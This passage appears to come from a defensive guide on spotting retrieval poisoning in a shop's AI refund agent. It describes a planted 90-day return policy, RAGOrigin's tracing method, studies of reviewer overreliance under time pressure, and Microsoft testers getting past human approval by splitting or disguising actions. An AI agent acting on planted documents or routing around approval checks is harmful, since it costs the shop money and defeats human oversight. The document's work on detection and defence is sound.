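The two passages differ in whether the source has authority over its claim. The supplier can decide how long to guarantee its own kettles, but the warehouse can't change the shop's return policy. The guarantee and the 30-day limit can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the limit applies to the shop's promise to take back a kettle and the guarantee is the supplier's promise to repair or replace it.

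The planted page has also replaced an answer the shop already had, since someone in Customer Service knows the correct return period and has written it down. An unfamiliar page may have no earlier answer to compare it with, so the reviewer can't settle the matter from the screen.

She should hold that part of the answer and have someone call the supplier, using the phone number in the purchase contract and not the one on the page, since an attacker who wrote the page could have listed their own number. If the supplier confirms the guarantee, the curator can admit the page to the store, listing the supplier as its owner and noting who confirmed the guarantee, so the next reviewer won't have to call again. If the supplier has never heard of the guarantee, the page should go to the security team.

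If a page is probably poisoned, the reviewer should be more discreet. She shouldn't ask the owner of the warehouse account about it, because a guilty owner could invent an excuse or remove other evidence. She shouldn't delete the page either, since investigators need its text and history. An administrator can stop the system from retrieving the page while keeping a copy. Investigators can then look for other pages from the same account and reopen earlier refunds that were based on them.

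Confusing the two cases does harm either way. If the employee treats the supplier's page as an attack, a customer may lose a guarantee they are entitled to, and the security team wastes a morning. If this happens every time a new supplier sends a document, reviewers will stop taking reports seriously. If the employee treats the planted page as merely new, she may ask its owner to confirm it, accept the reply and mark the page as checked. Later reviewers would then trust the page more than before.

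Sometimes the reviewer can't tell which case she has. She can still hold the answer, because that gives her time without accusing anyone or removing a useful document.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

A reviewer often finds out about a bad answer before she knows which document caused it. If the application saved the retrieved passages with the answer, she can start with them. Otherwise someone has to search the store, which may hold millions of passages.

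*Who Taught the Lie?* presents software called RAGOrigin for this search. It needs only the question, the wrong answer and access to the store. In the kettle example, someone would report the question about returns and the answer "90 days".

RAGOrigin ranks the stored passages by how closely they match the question and tests them in groups, usually of five. The model answers the question from each group alone, and another model checks whether its answer matches the original wrong one. The search stops once half of the groups tested haven't reproduced the error. If the top group leads to the wrong answer "90 days" and the second doesn't, RAGOrigin stops after ten passages. It looks beyond the top five because a planted passage in sixth place could move up and cause the same error once an administrator removed the others.

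The software then gives each candidate passage a responsibility score based on three measures:

responsibility = (closeness to the question + how well the passage predicts the question + how strongly it leads to the wrong answer) ÷ 3

The retrieval system provides the closeness measure. A small language model calculates the other two, which are the probability of the question and the probability of the wrong answer, each given only that passage. RAGOrigin puts all three measures on a common scale and averages them. It then splits the candidates into two clusters by score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

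The researchers tested RAGOrigin against nine attacks on five collections, with five planted passages per question. The attacks succeeded for 69% to 100% of questions before RAGOrigin removed the passages it labelled as poisoned, and for at most 1% afterwards. It mislabelled at most 3% of the clean passages it checked as poisoned, and missed almost no poisoned ones. It did nearly as well when attackers knew how it worked and when users reported the wrong answer in their own words.

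An earlier tracing method has a model read each passage and judge whether it caused the error. This is risky because the passage may contain instructions that influence the model's judgment. In tests of one such attack, the earlier method missed 79% of the planted passages in one collection and 87% in another. RAGOrigin avoids much of this problem by measuring how a passage affects an answer instead of asking a model to judge it.

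Each search took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent, but the researchers ran it on eight data-centre graphics processors. The programme committee that accepted the paper warned that the delay could become prohibitive without such equipment. In the main tests, the researchers also planted several similar passages for each question, and these probably form a clearer cluster than one altered policy would.

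A high score shows that a passage helped cause the answer, but not that anyone planted it. If the chatbot told a customer that she had 14 days, RAGOrigin would probably find the 2023 policy and label it poisoned. The source record would show that Customer Service had written it and later replaced it, so there would be no attacker to look for.

The researchers test for errors that come from the model itself by asking it the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that the document store didn't cause the error. This test identified 97% of ordinary errors in their experiments. It wouldn't identify an outdated policy as an honest mistake, because the model has no information about the shop's return period without a document.

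The committee's other worry, false complaints, is more serious. Suppose an attacker reports the correct answer, "30 days", as wrong. RAGOrigin would look for passages that lead to "30 days" and would probably select the genuine policy. Since it always divides the candidates into two clusters, it can flag a document even if nothing in the store is poisoned. If an administrator has set the system to delete whatever it selects, the genuine policy would be deleted, leaving the attacker's 90-day page with nothing to contradict it.

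The low error rates above don't apply to this case, because every complaint in the main tests concerned a successful attack. *Who Taught the Lie?* recommends having a person verify the result. That reviewer could go through the same five questions for each document RAGOrigin flags. If the document is an approved policy in the official folder, the reviewer should ask Customer Service about it before anyone removes it. The reviewer should also check who complained, because the complaint may be the only part of the attack that can be traced to the attacker.

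## Why reviewers short of time leave source details unused

An employee with forty refund requests waiting may not have time to work through five questions about a passage. Suppose she approves the 90-day refund even though "temporary warehouse account" was on her screen. The shop can't tell from her approval what went wrong.

The reviewer may have read only the recommendation and missed the account name. She may have seen the name without understanding it, for example because she started last week and assumed the warehouse handles returns. Or she may have found it odd and approved the refund anyway, because asking Customer Service would have taken ten minutes.

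Each failure needs its own remedy. Larger type might help an employee who overlooked the name, but it wouldn't teach a newcomer which department writes the return policy. An employee who doubts the passage needs time to check it, or someone she can pass it to. The shop could find out which failure occurred by asking the employee, soon after a review, who owned the passage and what she concluded from that.

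### Researchers who trusted the model less but kept its text

The best evidence that people can doubt an AI system's work and still use it comes from research staff at NASA. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed source information would make people more careful than ordinary citations do. In the study, 26 scientists and engineers edited text that a language model had written about research papers.

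The PaperTrail software breaks both the papers and the model's answers into single claims and matches them. A reader who clicks a claim in an answer sees the matching claim from a paper, with the evidence for it. Teal cards show claims the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims it leaves out. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. The comparison screen worked more like a commercial chatbot, where clicking a highlighted sentence brings up its source text.

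Each participant used one screen for the first task and the other for the second, in random order. The first task was to improve a summary of about 300 words comparing four papers on Mars exploration. The second was to improve a defence of one of those papers against criticisms a reviewer might make. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers while they edited. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the papers were 11 to 16 pages long, so nobody could have read all four properly.

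| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (1 means no edits to the draft) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Clicks on source information | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |

PaperTrail made participants trust the model less, but they kept about as much of its draft as before. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail that correlation almost vanished (0.06).

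More than half of the participants named lack of time as a problem. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and reported spending less time revising and checking as a result. Another didn't believe everything in the model's output but thought it "close enough to complete the task at hand". The employee makes a similar judgment when she approves a refund she has doubts about.

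Still, these remarks are the only evidence that time was the cause. Everyone had the same 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether an hour would have led to more editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer other explanations. Learning an unfamiliar screen may have used up attention that participants needed for editing, or they may have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of any serious problem.

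The software added to the time pressure. PaperTrail needed about 90 seconds on average to answer a question and match its claims, so four questions could use six of the 20 minutes. Participants could avoid the wait by choosing from a list of questions with prepared answers. A document's owner and date take almost no time to fetch, so a shop's review screen wouldn't have this delay.

The reliance score counts changed words, so a participant who checked a sentence and found it correct got the same score as one who never looked. Some participants may have made few but good edits, but nobody graded the final texts to find out. With only 26 participants, whose scores varied a lot, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in editing.

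The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the tools, some had typed gibberish, and others said slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information. This rule is sensible for judging an interface that people actually use, but it also removed some of the people in the greatest hurry, whose behaviour would be most useful to know here.

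The study differs from the shop in other ways too. The researchers planted no false documents, and PaperTrail showed which evidence each claim rested on, but not the source's owner or modification date. The shop's reviewer may be more likely to act on an owner label like "temporary warehouse account" because she can read it in a second, whereas comparing a column of claims takes minutes. She also has more at stake than the NASA volunteers, who were editing text about unfamiliar papers and would have harmed nobody by leaving a mistake in it.

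### What a deadline changes

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied time pressure to study its effects on people solving logic puzzles about sick aliens. Participants used an alien's symptoms and a list of rules to work out which medicine to prescribe. An AI system also gave recommendations, but only 60% were for the best medicine. Another 20% were for a correct medicine that treated fewer symptoms, and 20% were for a wrong one.

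In the first experiment, 159 people worked on puzzles in four five-minute blocks, two with on-screen timers and two without. One timer counted down the time left in the block. The other showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, but participants could keep working. Some people saw the AI's advice with each puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and for others the arrangement varied by puzzle and sometimes included no advice.

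| When the advice appeared | Seconds per puzzle: no timer | Timer | Poor advice followed: no timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 48 | 39 | 51% | 56% |
| After a first answer | 65 | 56 | 37% | 42% |
| Varied | 61 | 44 | 59% | 65% |

*"Poor advice" means a recommendation that was wrong or second-best.*

People in every group followed poor advice slightly more often with the timers on, though for people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

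People who had worked against the timers kept up much the same pace after the timers disappeared, which weakened the comparison by blurring the difference between the two conditions. Something similar might happen at the shop, where an employee who learned to approve refunds during the Christmas rush could still be skipping the source details in February.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. This time, people who saw the advice with the puzzle followed significantly more poor advice under time pressure (p = 0.008). With timers, they also worked faster and followed more poor advice than people who had to answer before seeing the advice. Without timers, neither difference between the two groups was significant.

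Swaroop and colleagues favour anchoring as the explanation, a tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner. The recommendation to pay is often the first thing a reviewer reads, so the shop's employee would start from "refund" and might run out of time before the warehouse account changed her mind.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. In the first experiment, people who saw the advice with the puzzle worked about a fifth faster under the timers, while their accuracy score fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. The AI gave the best answer most of the time, so following it without much thought usually worked. It doesn't work when the AI relies on a poisoned passage, but such cases would be too rare to show up in an average.

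By contrast, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that participants were more likely to follow an AI's suggestions when they had longer to make their final decision. Their paper, *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated that time from the time people had to look at the problem first. The effect of the time allowed for this first look depended on the task.

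This counts against the simple idea that people become more independent when they have more time. It doesn't contradict the alien experiments outright, because following a suggestion is a mistake only if the suggestion is bad. But people may spend the extra time on the AI's reasoning and find it convincing. An employee with five spare minutes could spend them rereading the agent's case for the refund, which rests on the planted page, when only checking who owns that page would help her.

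A deadline probably increases overreliance when the recommendation comes first, though by how much is unclear. The puzzles also differ from review work because everything participants needed was on the screen. They could find the right answer if they were willing to spend another half-minute, but the shop's employee may have to wait for a colleague to return her call.

### People who always check and people who never do

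Many people don't check even without a deadline, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

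Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites (those other than chatbots and AI-written search summaries) for all six questions, 63 visited none, and 54 visited them for only some questions.

Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether participants looked elsewhere, which suggests they were not good at sensing which answers needed checking. Whether they looked depended on the person, particularly on how much he or she trusted chatbots in general. One participant explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

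What people say about their checking doesn't necessarily match what they do. When asked afterwards, 115 of the 199 said they checked under certain conditions, often because an answer sounded wrong, but 54 visited websites selectively. Some of the others may have consulted a second chatbot instead. A manager who asks reviewers whether they check suspicious passages should probably not rely on the answer.

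Participants who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions. This is a weak check, and it is even less reliable against a poisoned document. If the employee asks the shop's agent whether the 90-day policy is genuine, the model answering her has just read the planted page.

The chatbot's answers always included links, but these accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Participants who wanted to check an answer nearly always used pages they had found themselves, and the nearby search button must have encouraged this. Searching is sensible for a question about dolphins, since it leads to sources the chatbot didn't pick. But an employee can't look up most internal documents on the web, so the source record may be the only quick evidence she has.

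Checking didn't guarantee a right answer either. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that many people stopped as soon as one other source agreed with the chatbot. The researchers had also chosen questions on which the web is misleading, so a quick search was more likely to go wrong than one on an everyday question.

Constant suspicion also causes errors. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones. At the shop, a reviewer like this would catch the planted page but might also deny a customer the new supplier's genuine guarantee.

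The people in this study may be unusual, because many others left when they learned they had to install tracking software. Some of those who stayed may have searched in another browser. In the alien puzzles, people who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten too, with or without timers, which also gives some support to the split between people who check and people who don't.

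An employer who gives all reviewers more time may mostly help those who already want to check, since the 63 people who never visited a website had as much time as they wanted.

### Hidden details, long lists and convincing answers

Other conditions probably make source details easier to overlook. The evidence is strongest for details behind a click. Most people in the citation studies did not open them, and an employee in a hurry has even less time to do so.

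The number of passages behind an answer also matters. Suppose the employee has an hour for her forty requests, or 90 seconds each, and needs five seconds to read the owner, location and date of one passage. Five passages take 25 seconds. If the agent has searched twice and retrieved ten, the details take 50 seconds, more than half her time for the request, before she reads the passages themselves. She will probably check only the first two or three, so she could miss the attacker's page if it is the eighth.

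Participants in the PaperTrail study had similar complaints. One called the screen cluttered for a small laptop, and the nested windows sometimes left room for only a line or two of text. This happened even though Martin-Boyle and colleagues had set out to keep the effort of using the screen low.

A plausible answer removes the main reason people give for checking. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues often said that they looked further when an answer sounded wrong, and a well-written forgery doesn't sound wrong. The planted page's 90 days is an ordinary return period, so it wouldn't prompt a tired employee to check.

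Tone can add to this effect. Yazan and colleagues gave half of the participants a chatbot that presented the same answers in a friendlier tone, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". Those participants agreed more often with its wrong answers, although they checked about as often as the others. Few mentioned the chatbot's friendliness when explaining their decisions. A shop that makes its agent sound helpful may therefore make its reviewers slightly less careful, although the experiment did not involve refund reviews.

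### Too many warnings and too few attacks

Reviewers who see many false alarms may start dismissing warnings unread. In the earlier example of 10,000 passages, a reviewer would see about three false alarms for every real warning if the software combined three warning signs, and about 25 if it combined only two. The effect on reviewers is conjecture, because none of the experiments described here varied the number of false alarms.

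PaperTrail's designers set a loose threshold for flagging unsupported evidence, partly to avoid tiring people with alerts. Some flags were still bound to be misleading, because PaperTrail's method for finding claims recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims in tests on two collections of scientific text. When PaperTrail found no support for a statement, participants couldn't easily tell whether the model had made a mistake or PaperTrail had missed the relevant passage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think this may be one reason people didn't edit more.

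People can tire of approval requests even when the requests carry no warning. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists consent fatigue, the habit of approving requests automatically after seeing too many, among the reasons human approval failed to stop harmful actions in security tests.

Attacks are also rare, which makes all of this worse. If one passage in 500 is poisoned and the employee reviews 100 a day, she sees a poisoned one once a week on average. If she approves it, she may never find out, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

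This deprives the reviewer of the practice she would need to improve. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that people develop reliable intuitions only when errors follow some regular pattern and they find out whether their judgments were right. Work with AI systems often meets neither condition. An employee could review refunds for three years and believe she is good at spotting suspicious documents without ever knowingly having seen one.

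### Knowing what an owner's name means

An owner's name is useful only to a reviewer who knows what that owner normally does. A long-serving employee will see at once that the warehouse shouldn't be writing return policies, but a newcomer may not, and a contractor who reviews requests for five shops almost certainly won't. In a large company, even an experienced reviewer might be unsure whether "Customer Operations" and "Customer Service" are the same department.

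No experiment described here tested this with document owners. The nearest evidence is the browser survey in which most participants said a page was Google's even though a TinyURL address was visible. Some may not have read the address, and others may have read it without knowing which part identifies the site's owner. We can't tell these groups apart from the survey, but a designer would need to, because an explanation would help only the second.

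In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers and were less accurate when it was wrong. At the shop, the same could happen to an employee who has handled hundreds of returns and assumes she would notice a change in the policy.

Participants who knew AI terms such as "hallucination" and "retrieval-augmented generation" didn't check more often than the others, but they chose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong. They may have made better use of whatever they read. If the same is true of source details, a reviewer who knows the company's departments could learn more from a glance than a newcomer would from a careful look. That is a guess, since knowing technical terms is very different from knowing who owns the return policy.

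### When stopping costs the reviewer more than approving

A reviewer who sees the warehouse account and knows what it means may still approve the refund. If her manager counts the requests she completes, holding one lowers her score that day. The customer may complain about the delay, and if the passage turns out to be sound, she will look overcautious. If she approves a bad refund, the loss may come to light months later or not at all.

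Such incentives probably matter, although none of the experiments described here varied the reward for stopping. The NASA study comes closest to showing what happens without such a reward. Its participants received no money and no benefit from finding an error, and they left most of the model's draft unchanged.

Skipping the source details can even be reasonable. Suppose the employee earns $18 an hour, so a one-minute check costs the shop 30 cents. One request in 500 rests on a planted page, and each bad refund costs $40. If a check always catches a planted page, it saves 8 cents on average:

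average saving = $40 ÷ 500 = $0.08

By this calculation, the shop loses money by having her check every kettle. For a $4,000 payment, the same minute saves $8 on average, so the check is clearly worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that reviewers must check everything is likely to fail, since people soon notice that most of the checks are pointless.

However, the calculation treats each refund as a separate event. A planted page stays in the document store and keeps producing bad answers until somebody reports it. If each page would otherwise lead to 50 more refunds, catching it the first time saves $2,040, and the average check is then worth about $4. Almost all of that benefit goes to the shop, which avoids refunds that other employees would have approved later. The employee who checked sees only that she finished fewer requests than a colleague.

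## Fitting source checks into the time available

Reviewers can check sources only if their manager leaves them time. In an invented example, an employee at the kitchenware shop reviews 240 items in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 120 seconds per item if she takes no breaks. Each item is an answer or a proposed refund that draws on five retrieved passages. Reading the item takes 60 seconds and checking one source document takes 45, so she can check only one of the five. If one of them is the planted return policy and she picks at random, she will miss it four times out of five.

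By contrast, she can read all five source lines (the owner, location and date beside each passage) in 25 seconds.

| What she does for every item | Seconds per item | Reviewers needed for 240 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the item only | 60 | 0.5 |
| Also reads five source lines | 85 | 0.7 |
| Also opens one source, without reading the lines | 105 | 0.9 |
| Reads the lines and opens one source | 130 | 1.1 |
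| Opens all five sources | 285 | 2.4 |

Few shops would more than double their staff to open every source. Reading the lines leaves the reviewer 35 seconds per item, or two hours and 20 minutes per shift. She could use that time to open one source for 186 of the items or to make 14 ten-minute calls to Customer Service, and the lines help her choose which items to spend it on. She can move time between items only if her manager sets a target for the whole shift instead of a 120-second timer on each item.

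Small layout decisions matter when a reviewer checks about 1,200 lines per shift. If she had to spend three seconds clicking to see each line, she would lose an hour per shift.

Software can do the checks that need no judgement, such as whether the original document still exists and whether its text has changed since indexing. It can also group passages by document, so if five passages come from two documents, a reviewer has two source lines to read instead of five.

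### Sorting passages before review

The software can use fixed rules to filter out many passages before the employee sees them. It can exclude a passage if the text no longer matches the hash in its signed record, or if the approval system lists the policy as superseded. The second rule needs an exception for customers who bought their kettle while the old policy applied. The screen should list what the software excluded, in case an attacker has marked the genuine policy as superseded.

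If a passage comes from the official folder, belongs to the expected department and hasn't changed since its approval, the employee can skip the source check, but she still reads the answer.

Everything else needs a person. That includes new sources, missing owners, recent edits and passages that contradict each other.

Suppose 90% of passages pass. An item needs no source check only if all five of its passages do:

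share of items with nothing to check = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

That leaves 98 of the 240 items, with 120 flagged passages among them. The employee can read every item, read the source lines for those 98 and open all 120 flagged passages in about six hours and 11 minutes. The rest of the shift is free for breaks, second sources and phone calls. If only 80% of passages pass, the work takes slightly more than eight hours and no longer fits in the shift.

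The calculation assumes that flagged passages are spread evenly. In practice, many questions retrieve the same few documents, so a harmless edit to the return policy could flag most of a morning's refunds at once. The software should let the reviewer check that edit once and apply the result to every item that uses the edited text.

### A score for sources with something to gain

Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose sorting web pages before a model writes its answer. They focus mainly on sources that have a stake in the subject, such as a kettle review site that earns a commission on each sale. A model may repeat the site's advice without mentioning the commission. The software can pass a page, exclude it, send it to a person, or keep it and disclose the stake beside the claim.

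A person rates each page from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, on four qualities: its material interest in the question (I), how strongly it argues for one side (A), how poorly it discloses its interest (O), and how independent it appears (P). Apparent independence raises the score because a hidden interest misleads people more when the page looks neutral. The score is the geometric mean of the four ratings:

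score = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

Suppose the kettle review site gets 1 for interest, 0.75 for advocacy, 0.5 for poor disclosure and 0.75 for apparent independence. The product is 0.28 and the score is 0.73, well above the main threshold of 0.50. If the site clearly disclosed its commission, its rating for poor disclosure would fall to zero, and so would the score. An ordinary average of the four ratings would still be 0.63.

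This makes some sense for advertising, since a reader who knows about the commission can allow for it, but it works badly for poisoning. The planted return policy has no visible commercial interest, so a rater would probably rate its interest zero, and the other three ratings would no longer matter. Zhou and Qian warn that a low score doesn't mean a page is safe. For internal documents, one serious mismatch, such as the wrong owner, should be enough to send a passage to a person.

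To calibrate the score, two reviewers rated 200 real web pages, ten for each of 20 questions. They couldn't properly assess 14, mostly because the page was missing, wrong or behind a paywall. Of the other 186 pages, 72 (39%) reached the threshold. The share was 55% for both product recommendations and software comparisons, but about 20% for health, finance and local services.

If 39% of a shop's passages needed a person to check their source, and those passages were spread evenly, only about 9% of items with five passages would need no source check. Zhou and Qian limit the work by first deciding which questions need closer review. They average the scores of a question's pages, giving more weight to pages near the top of the search results. A question qualifies if the average is at least 0.50 and at least two pages each score 0.50 or more. Only two of the 20 questions qualified. The two-page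 rule prevents one extreme page from triggering a review, but it would also miss an attacker who had planted only one page.

Excluding every page at or above the threshold left 62% of the evidence, again weighted by search rank, and at least three pages for 19 of the 20 questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 left only 46%. These figures show how much material strict sorting can remove, but they don't measure how well software could sort the pages, because they come from the human ratings. Zhou and Qian didn't generate answers from the remaining pages.

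The ratings are also uncertain. Each reviewer rated half of the pages and no page got a second rating, so we don't know how often two reviewers would agree. With this formula, a disagreement over whether one rating should be zero could move a page from the top of the queue to the bottom.

One of their rules would suit any sorting software: a page it can't open should go to a person or be replaced, and never pass automatically.

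### Making the reviewer use the record

Sorting gives the employee time to check the flagged passages, but she may still approve them without looking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, found that a substantial minority of users were prepared to trust the system's output without checking it, even though they liked the system and it let them check. The shop could require the employee to answer a question about the source, impose a delay, add a second reviewer, or automatically hold actions based on new sources.

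*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forced checks with people who were choosing which ingredient to replace in a pictured meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Participants had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or click to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people. The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time.

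| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's error | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced checks helped people catch the AI's errors, but not enough to match people working without AI. They didn't improve overall results, and the three kinds of check didn't differ significantly from one another. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the improvement when the AI's suggestion was wrong was significant only for people who enjoy demanding thought.

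Participants found the forced checks more complex, and they handled wrong suggestions best in the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using these checks only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

A delay is easy to add, but thirty seconds on each of the 240 items would take up two hours of the employee's time if she just waited. She would lose much less time if the screen showed the passages and their source lines before the recommendation, because she would read them during the delay.

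Withholding the AI's help can backfire, though. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which early access to a language model improved people's critical thinking under time pressure, but could impair it when they had enough time. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), Chen and Gero dropped long delays from their designs because these might feel like a punishment. They tested six other obstacles on 24 people doing short writing tasks, including one that hid the chatbot's reply unless the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and time. The effort helped when people put it into the task, but got in the way when it went into doing what the interface required.

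A required question can direct the employee's effort to the source if she has to look at the record to answer it. For example, she would have to find the owner to answer "Which department owns the 90-day policy?", and the software can check her answer, whereas she could click "yes" to "Did you check the source?" without looking. Even if she answers correctly, she would still have to recognise that the warehouse is the wrong department to own the policy.

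Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tried something similar with 293 parents deciding whether to accept the privacy policy of a children's app. Everyone had to scroll to the end, yet parents who saw plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it. Splitting the policy into highlighted sections, each with a five-second minimum, raised the median to 55 seconds. The share who then passed a quiz rose from 17% to 31%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When parents could accept the policy without passing the quiz, 97% of those who failed accepted it.

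Other parents had to review the material and retake the quiz if they failed, and couldn't accept the policy if they failed again. Two-thirds of the 113 who retook it improved their score, but only 29 passed. In one of these groups, 44% called the process a burden, compared with 17% of those who saw plain text. Requiring people to pass a quiz can block uninformed approvals, but many will still not understand the material, and many will resent the process.

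The wording of the question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some to imagine a key step changing, and some to do both, while others were asked no questions. People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only compared with those who imagined a change. After adjustment for individual differences, people who identified assumptions were less accurate overall than people who were asked no questions. Participants found the two questions together more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't produce better results.

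Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to a forced source check, in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. Thirty-four employees of a large company edited AI-written answers to personnel questions, with the correct document available. Depending on their group, they had to read the document first, had to write their own answer first, or saw highlights where the AI's answer resembled the document. The forced checks improved the answers overall, but didn't significantly reduce the harm done by wrong AI suggestions. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting one. A reviewer could likewise select "warehouse" as the owner and still approve the refund.

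These experiments didn't test a second reviewer or an automatic hold, so the case for either is theoretical. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of planted pages, two together would catch 84%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because both would see the same source lines, and an insider's edit could fool them both. The second reviewer would help more if she came from the department responsible for the subject and judged the item before seeing her colleague's decision.

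An automatic hold works even if nobody notices a warning. The software stops any consequential action that relies on unconfirmed text until someone responsible for the subject confirms the text. A hold that expired after a week would only make an attacker wait a week. An edit to an old document should count as new text, or an attacker could avoid the hold by changing a policy the shop already trusts. Customers will sometimes have to wait while a sound document is confirmed, but one ten-minute call about the new supplier's guarantee could settle every later question about it.

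| Check | Cost for the 98 flagged items | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Required question, 8 seconds | 13 minutes | The reviewer answers correctly and approves anyway |
| 30-second delay | 49 minutes | The reviewer waits without looking |
| Second reviewer, 85 seconds | 2 hours 19 minutes | Both reviewers miss the same thing |
| Automatic hold | 10 minutes per new source | The attacker controls the account that confirms it |

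*The times are invented, apart from the 30-second delay that Buçinca and colleagues used.*

The hold looks like the best protection for large payments, because it adds little work to each later decision and works even when the reviewer is tired. A required question suits ordinary refunds with an unusual source line, but asking it every time would be a mistake. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forced checks made people's deference to AI worse, and it mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

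### Matching the check to the possible damage

Microsoft recommends stricter approval requirements for AI agents' actions the harder they are to reverse and the more they can affect. The advice comes from a year of test attacks on AI agents, in which Microsoft's testers exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Although the advice is about approving actions, the same principle can guide how thoroughly a reviewer checks the sources behind them.

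| Action | Reversible? | What it can affect | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to descale a kettle | Yes | One customer | Show the source lines |
| Refund $40 | Partly | A small sum | Ask about the owner if a source line is unusual |
| Pay a supplier $4,000 | With difficulty | A large sum | Require a second source with a different owner |
| Delete customer records | Perhaps not | Many customers | Hold until the responsible department confirms the instruction |

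*The levels are an illustration of how a shop might apply the advice.*

Fixed code should determine which level of checking applies. Microsoft's testers sometimes bypassed human approval by manipulating systems where the approval step wasn't guaranteed to run. If a model determines when approval is needed, a planted document could cause it to classify a payment as routine.

The testers also split harmful plans into steps that each looked too minor to need review. At the shop, a planted page could lead to fifty $40 refunds, each too small to trigger a hold. The software should therefore add up the refunds that rely on each document. With a $500 limit, it would stop the thirteenth refund and keep the loss to $480 instead of $2,000.

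An agent can also combine a harmless action with a harmful one in a single request. Microsoft advises splitting such requests before anyone approves them, and writing the approval text from the commands the software will run. An agent that has read a page planted by an attacker might describe a payment as "resolving a return". The employee approving the payment should see the amount, the recipient and the sources for each.

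### Attacks on the sorter

Sorting gives attackers a new target. Someone who learns that approved policies in the official folder skip the source check will try to put a false figure there, perhaps with a stolen password. An attacker could also upload hundreds of odd but harmless files to fill the review queue and hide one that matters. Reviewers may also come to assume that anything the software passes is safe and stop thinking about it.

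When a classifier decides which questions need a closer source check, any question it misses can skip that check altogether. Results from Zhou and Qian give some support to this worry. They trained simple text classifiers to predict from a question's wording whether its sources needed closer review. One found only 49% of the questions that needed it, and 45% of the questions it selected didn't. A list of risky words found 63%, but with more false alarms. Zhou and Qian used constructed questions and nobody was trying to fool the software, so an attacker might get even more questions past it.

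Rules based on the store's own records make the attack harder, especially if any edited text goes back for review. Grouping uploads by account would let a reviewer deal with hundreds of odd files in one decision. But an attacker can predict the rules and, with enough access, satisfy them all.

A random sample is harder to plan around. Suppose the software selects 5% of passed items for a full check. If a planted page gets past the sorter and leads to 50 refunds, the chance that at least one enters the sample is high:

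1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the reviewer recognises the problem in only 60% of the sampled items, the chance of catching the page is still about 78%. In the earlier example, 142 items pass per shift, so the sample would include about seven. Opening all five sources for each item would take 26 minutes in total, which fits into the time that sorting saved.

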